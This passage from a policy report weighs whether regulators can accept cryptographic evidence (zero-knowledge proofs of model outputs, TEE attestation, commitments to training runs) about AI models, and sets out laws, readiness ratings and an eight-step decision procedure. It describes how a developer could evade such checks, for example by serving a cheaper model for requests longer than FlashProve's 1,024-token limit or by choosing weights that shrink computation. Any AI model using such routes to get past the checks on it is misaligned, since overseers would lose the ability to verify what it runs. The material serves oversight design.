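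The missing settings could greatly affect how hard a proof is to forge. The claim about quantum computers suggests a hash-based system, in which the verifier checks random positions in encoded data. If the encoding doubles the length of the data, each position checked adds one bit of security under a conjecture that many designers have relied on, but only about half a bit under the proved bounds. A proof with 100 such checks therefore has 100 bits of security under the conjecture, but only about 50 under the proved bounds. At a billion attempts a second, a forger would need about 40 trillion years to make 2^100 attempts, but only 13 days to make 2^50.

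Designers can also add a puzzle that the prover must solve before it learns which positions the verifier will check. A puzzle that takes about a million attempts adds 20 bits of security, because a forger has to solve it again for each attempted forgery. To check a claim of 100 bits of security, an outsider needs to know the encoding, the number of checks, the difficulty of the puzzle and the designer's mathematical assumption. This information would fit on one page without revealing the program's source code.

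The November survey by Xia and colleagues still takes its figures on Attestable from the company's own blog post. The company's system may be sound, but regulators have no standard that would require the company to show this. No standard required Anthropic to publish FlashProve's code either.

### Whether to standardise now

Companies that buy or build equipment have good reasons to want standards soon. Makers of hardware security modules (HSMs) are unlikely to support keys for fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) without them. Developers that face several regulators would rather prepare one kind of evidence than a different kind for each country. Until a standard exists, each supplier chooses its own security level and way of describing it, as Attestable did.

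The case for waiting to standardise is that the technology keeps changing. Xia and colleagues point out that within a few years, proof systems have moved to a different kind of polynomial, from elliptic-curve to hash-based commitments, and from 256-bit numbers to much smaller ones. They warn that a chip designed for one generation could be obsolete before it ships. A standard could likewise be obsolete before it is finished. Work on the CKKS standard began in December 2023, and almost three years later it was still a draft. If a committee had begun standardising zkLLM when it appeared in 2024, it might now be finishing a standard for a system that is about 40 times slower than FlashProve and relies on elliptic curves.

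Kettle, one of the 60 previews in NIST's call, is a small example of the risk. It is a threshold version of HAWK, the signature scheme that an AI system broke in July, and its latest write-up dates from September. NIST can easily drop such a candidate from an open call, but a regulator that had already written HAWK into its rules would have to change them and replace the software.

But waiting has drawbacks too. Developers will make claims about their models in the meantime, and regulators will have to accept or reject whatever evidence they get. There is also no obvious date by which the technology will have settled, now that AI systems are finding faster methods and new attacks.

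A middle course is to standardise the statements and formats first and leave the choice of proof system open. The statement for claim (a) stays the same whether the developer uses FlashProve or a successor. The format would include fields for the proof system, its version and its settings, and the regulator would keep a short list of acceptable systems, each with an expiry date. TRACE takes a similar approach to attestation by combining existing standards and allowing for different chips.

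The list of permitted proof systems has to be short. If it has ten entries, a dishonest developer can choose the weakest, and the regulator's software needs ten verifiers, any of which could have a fault. The list also needs a procedure for removing an entry quickly. Industry has only begun to work on making cryptography easy to replace. In November 2026, ANSI's *Preparing for Quantum* (2026) asked for views on a possible initiative to coordinate standards for replacing encryption without rebuilding the systems that use it.

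Statements are also hard to separate from proof systems, because each system has its own way of committing to the weights and a commitment made for one can't be used in another. The evaluators could publish a SHA-256 fingerprint of the files as the model's permanent identity, then sign a separate commitment for each proof system on the list. They would have to compute every commitment from those same files, so somebody independent would need access to the weights again whenever the regulator added a system.

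The statement must also name the specific weights, not just the model's type or size. Xia and colleagues describe how a provider can keep a model's declared architecture and number of parameters but choose weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. A proof that "a 31-billion-parameter model" gave the answer would still be valid after this substitution, but a proof tied to the evaluators' fingerprint of the weights would fail.

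The middle course seems the best of the three, because most of what it produces would remain usable if the proof system changed. A regulator could begin with the statement for claim (a), a one-page form for reporting computing costs and security settings, and a set of deliberately faulty proofs that every verifier must reject. The faulty proofs should include one with an altered weight, one with a shortened answer and one that reuses an old random number. Engineers would need to generate new examples for each proof system, but the list of faults would stay much the same.

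## When a regulator can accept cryptographic evidence

The main AI laws in the EU and the United States neither require nor forbid cryptographic evidence about how a company trained a model or which model it runs, so regulators have to decide for themselves whether to accept it. In the example audit, a regulator could begin a trial of sampled proofs for claim (a) and accept a secret test in protected hardware for claim (c) if the machine is in a neutral building. For claim (b), the regulator should rely on inspections and records, because nobody has built a complete system for proving a training run.

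### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act mentions cryptography in Recital 133, but only as a way to mark AI-generated content. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 lets a provider show compliance by following a code of practice or a European standard, or by other adequate means that the Commission assesses. A provider could offer a cryptographic proof as one of these other means, but the Commission would not have to accept it.

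California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on what developers publish. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups both with parts of the EU's AI Act for this reason. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to publish a safety framework that addresses their use of outside assessors. Developers that make materially false statements about catastrophic risk face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original bill also required outside auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

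New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements that help safety and transparency. It might use this power to request a signed fingerprint of a model's weights. Requiring cryptographic proofs for individual answers would be harder to justify under the law's wording.

Illinois goes further in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have worked with experts in the safety of advanced models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same audit duty in the enacted law.

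Illinois auditors can see everything they reasonably need, but the developer may require them to work on its premises and forbid them to copy files or take notes. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This format does not make a summary harder to falsify.

Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Those standards could specify what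 evidence an auditor should accept.

| Rule | Who checks the developer | Position on cryptographic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, which can inspect weights and code | Allows it as another adequate means of compliance |
| California, SB 53 | The attorney general, who can seek penalties | Ignores it |
| New York, RAISE Act | A state office and the attorney general | Ignores it, but the office can add reporting duties |
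| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent auditor, from 2028 | Does not name it, but leaves auditors free to use it |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors | Depends on the control standards and the auditors |

The New York and Illinois laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The example model was trained with far fewer, so only the EU's threshold could apply to it.

### Who would check the proofs

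A law that lets auditors choose the evidence works only if they can judge that evidence. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported more than 524 companies that assess AI systems or help others to do so. Independent assessors were a relatively small part of that market.

According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the roadmap's main concerns are that it is unclear which standards assessors should apply, that the UK's national accreditation body has not accredited any of the existing certifications, and that companies struggle to find qualified staff. Burges Salmon's list of skills includes machine learning, law and ethics, data governance and technical standards, but not cryptography. Many assessors would therefore probably need outside specialists to judge a proof system.

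The government promised a consortium to work on these problems. The consortium's tasks include considering technical ways to give auditors access to AI systems, according to another law firm, Wiggin (2025). *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the trade association techUK, announced the consortium's launch in June. In its first year, the consortium plans to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assessors need and list the information they need from clients. Professional certification would come later, possibly after the first Illinois audits begin.

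### How ready the tools are

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, and in September, 20 ways of governing models in use. Both reviews rate each one as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". In the September review, "near-term" means about two to three years and "requires R&D" about five to ten. Where the evidence was mixed, Ansari chose the less favourable rating.

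| Method | Review | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | April | Currently deployable |
| Cloud companies' billing records | April | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring, to detect large computations | April | Currently deployable |
| TEE attestation of training and other workloads | April | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | April | Requires R&D |
| TEE attestation of a model's answers | September | Near-term |
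| Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers | September | Requires R&D |
| Reports of evaluation results | September | Currently deployable, but requires R&D if the results need cryptographic attestation |

The two ratings for TEEs differ partly because a large training run needs attestation across thousands of GPUs, while a trained model can often run on one or a few.

A second person independently rated seven of the September review's methods, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, where the second rater was stricter. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven methods, changing one rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13. The ratings are best read as one expert's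 careful judgement.

For 15 of the 20 methods in the September review, a major provider already uses the underlying technology, such as usage records, customer identification or output filters. That does not mean the methods would satisfy a regulator, so Ansari also rated them against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user and someone who fine-tunes the model. Against a state that deploys a model on its own servers, 17 methods were inadequate and three gave partial protection. Nobody else checked these ratings.

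The adversary in the example audit is a company, so the result for a moderately capable deployer is more relevant. Only TEE attestation and signed records of a model's tool calls were adequate against such a deployer. Both depend on cryptography, so this result supports using cryptography where a company might cheat. But the TEE rating seems too high, because researchers extracted attestation keys from current Intel and AMD machines in 2025.

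Ansari rated zero-knowledge proofs inadequate against a state deployer because no provider offered them, not because anyone could forge them. Ansari also judged that they required orders of magnitude too much computation for the largest models. The review's evidence on providers dates from May 2026, before Attestable's results in August and FlashProve's release in November.

FlashProve makes it practical for a developer to prove a sample of its answers. On Ansari's scale, sampled proofs now fit "near-term" better than "requires R&D", because the technology exists and the remaining work is mostly testing and integration. They are not yet deployable, since FlashProve is a prototype that handles only short texts. Proofs of training have not made comparable progress, so "requires R&D" still looks right for them.

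### Eight steps for deciding

A regulator can work through the following steps in order. Each step includes a reason to stop, so the regulator can avoid paying for a proof that could not settle the question.

1. Write the claim as a precise statement and list what it leaves out. Stop if the legal duty mainly concerns something on that list, because even a valid proof would then miss the rule.
2. Decide who might cheat and what they could do. A careless engineer, a company trying to save money and a state that can open up chips call for different defences. Stop if the adversary is beyond every available tool.
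3. Choose the cheapest tool that proves this claim against this adversary. Stop if the supplier will not publish enough for outsiders to assess its security.
4. Set how many answers or training steps to check, and calculate the chance of catching the smallest violation that matters. Stop if that chance is too low or if the developer can predict the sample.
5. List every key, its holder and the way others would learn of a theft. Stop if the developer controls a key that is supposed to provide an independent check on the developer.
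6. Name the standard for each part of the evidence. Where none exists, specify the proof system, its version and its settings. Stop if two competent experts could read these requirements and disagree about whether a proof meets them.
7. Have someone independent of the developer and the supplier run the verifier, including on deliberately faulty proofs. Stop if it accepts one of them, or if only the supplier can run it.
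8. Announce in advance what will follow a failed or missing proof. Stop if failure has no consequences, or if a single honest fault would automatically bring a fine.

The last step is difficult because even honest proofs can fail. Suppose that chip errors and software faults cause one honest proof in 10,000 to fail. With 100,000 proofs a day, an honest developer in the example audit would have about ten failures a day. If the regulator ignored the first ten each day, a developer with more reliable equipment could use a different model for up to 10,000 of its 100 million daily answers and usually stay within the allowance.

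The regulator should investigate each failed proof. If the prover made a random error, a second attempt will succeed. If the answer was substituted, or a faulty chip changed it when the model first wrote it, every attempt will fail. In those cases an inspector would have to rerun the question on the evaluated weights and compare the two answers.

Ansari suggests following the example of aviation, where accident investigators are separate from both the airlines and the regulator. Ansari also cites a proposal to separate incident reports from legal liability, which would give developers less reason to hide unintentional faults.

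### Verdicts on the example audit

Claim (a), that users reach the evaluated model, passes the first two steps if the evaluators tested the integer version that the developer serves. The most likely form of cheating is substituting a cheaper model on a large scale to save money, which a random sample would catch. Attestable's system suits a model of this size but fails the third step because Attestable has not published its proof system or settings. FlashProve passes that step, but engineers would have to adapt it to the example model.

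FlashProve has a gap at the fourth step because it cannot produce proofs for requests longer than 1,024 tokens. A dishonest developer could use the evaluated model for short requests and one that is cheaper to run for long requests. No standard covers FlashProve, and nobody has confirmed that the running code matches the protocol Anthropic proved secure. The regulator should accept these proofs in a trial, as evidence about short requests only. During the trial, a failed proof should lead to an inspection, not directly to a fine.

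Claim (b), about the training run, does not get past the third step. The regulator can still require the developer to commit to its dataset, starting weights and regular snapshots, and to get a timestamp for each commitment. These commitments stop the developer from rewriting its records after an investigation begins, but they do not show that the developer trained the model as declared.

Inspectors can then rerun parts of the training. Ansari describes Shavit's proposal to do this on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. One step of the example run takes about 1.7 chip-hours, so rerunning 17 randomly chosen steps would take about 28 chip-hours and cost less than $60. Recreating the weights at the start of each step from the nearest snapshot would add to the cost, and the neutral cluster would have to hold the secret weights. Even so, the computing is cheap enough that a regulator has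 little reason to wait for a zero-knowledge proof.

For claim (c), the secret test, the regulator can accept results from a TEE now, under strict conditions. The second step rules out a machine in the developer's building, since someone with physical access can extract an attestation key. The sixth step is easier for this claim than for the others because the IETF has published the basic attestation formats.

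The keys need the most care because attestation reports rely on elliptic curves. AI developers found the undisclosed weakness, reportedly in such curves, and the company under audit could be one of them. A neutral party should therefore buy, install and connect the machine, so that the tester does not depend on a signature alone to know which computer is answering.

FHE, the alternative for the most dangerous multiple-choice questions, stops at the seventh step until someone has tested the encrypted model on unusual questions.

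### What inspections, logs and penalties can do

Ordinary enforcement is available now and may be enough for much of this. Cloud companies already record what hardware each customer uses and for how long, because they charge for it. Ansari reports that software using such data and measurements of power and network use recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested the software on developers who try to disguise their work.

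Penalties can deter cheating even when detection is unlikely. At the speeds and prices used in the example audit, the computing needed to serve the model costs roughly $2 million a year. Secretly switching to a model that costs half as much would save about $1 million. If the EU imposed a fine of €15 million, the switch would lose money on average if the chance of detection exceeded about 7%.

A substitution on that scale would also involve engineers, any of whom could report it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law lets covered employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. A regulator with good informants and large fines might deter commercial cheating without checking cryptographic proofs.

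Penalties work less well when the motive is not money. A developer that gives special answers to a few people saves no money that way, and may have reasons that a fine does not outweigh. Random proofs are also weak against this, so a regulator worried about it needs user complaints, informants and targeted checks.

Records also have gaps. A developer that owns its chips may have no cloud bill, and a bill for chip-hours does not show the chips' utilisation, which could determine whether the example run exceeded the EU threshold. The H100's built-in counters track floating-point operations and could help to settle the question. But Ansari points out that engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware may be able to interfere with them.

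For claim (b), inspections with reruns are clearly the better choice for now. For claim (a), fines and informants may deter most commercial fraud, and sampled proofs are worth adding if the trial shows that they work reliably.

### What cryptography adds

Cryptography lets a regulator check what happened before an inspector arrived. An inspector who visits in June can see which model the servers are running then, but a user may complain about an answer from March. If the developer made a timestamped commitment to its log in March, the regulator can check that the log hasn't been changed since. The regulator can also test whether the evaluated weights produced the answer by checking a proof that doesn't expose the weights.

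A cryptographic fingerprint can also help when an auditor may not take a copy of the model. Under the Illinois rules, a developer can forbid an auditor to copy the weights, but the two could agree that the auditor may keep a fingerprint of them, which takes about a minute to compute for the example model. If a dispute arose two years later, a court could use the fingerprint to check whether the file the developer produced was the one the auditor examined. This requires no new research, and auditors could start with the first audits in 2028.

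Cryptographic proof has the greatest advantage over inspection when many regulators want to check the same claim. Regulators can rely on an inspection only if they trust the inspector. A developer can send the same zero-knowledge proof to 50 regulators, and each can check it without seeing the weights. The regulators still have to agree on whose commitment to the weights to trust.

Ansari found that methods such as TEE attestation play only a supporting role in domestic regulation, because regulators can enforce rules directly. They become central in international agreements, because countries can recognise one another's attestations even where they have no right to send inspectors. Such evidence covers only the models and computers that a country has declared, so finding undeclared ones would still take inspections, power monitoring and intelligence work.
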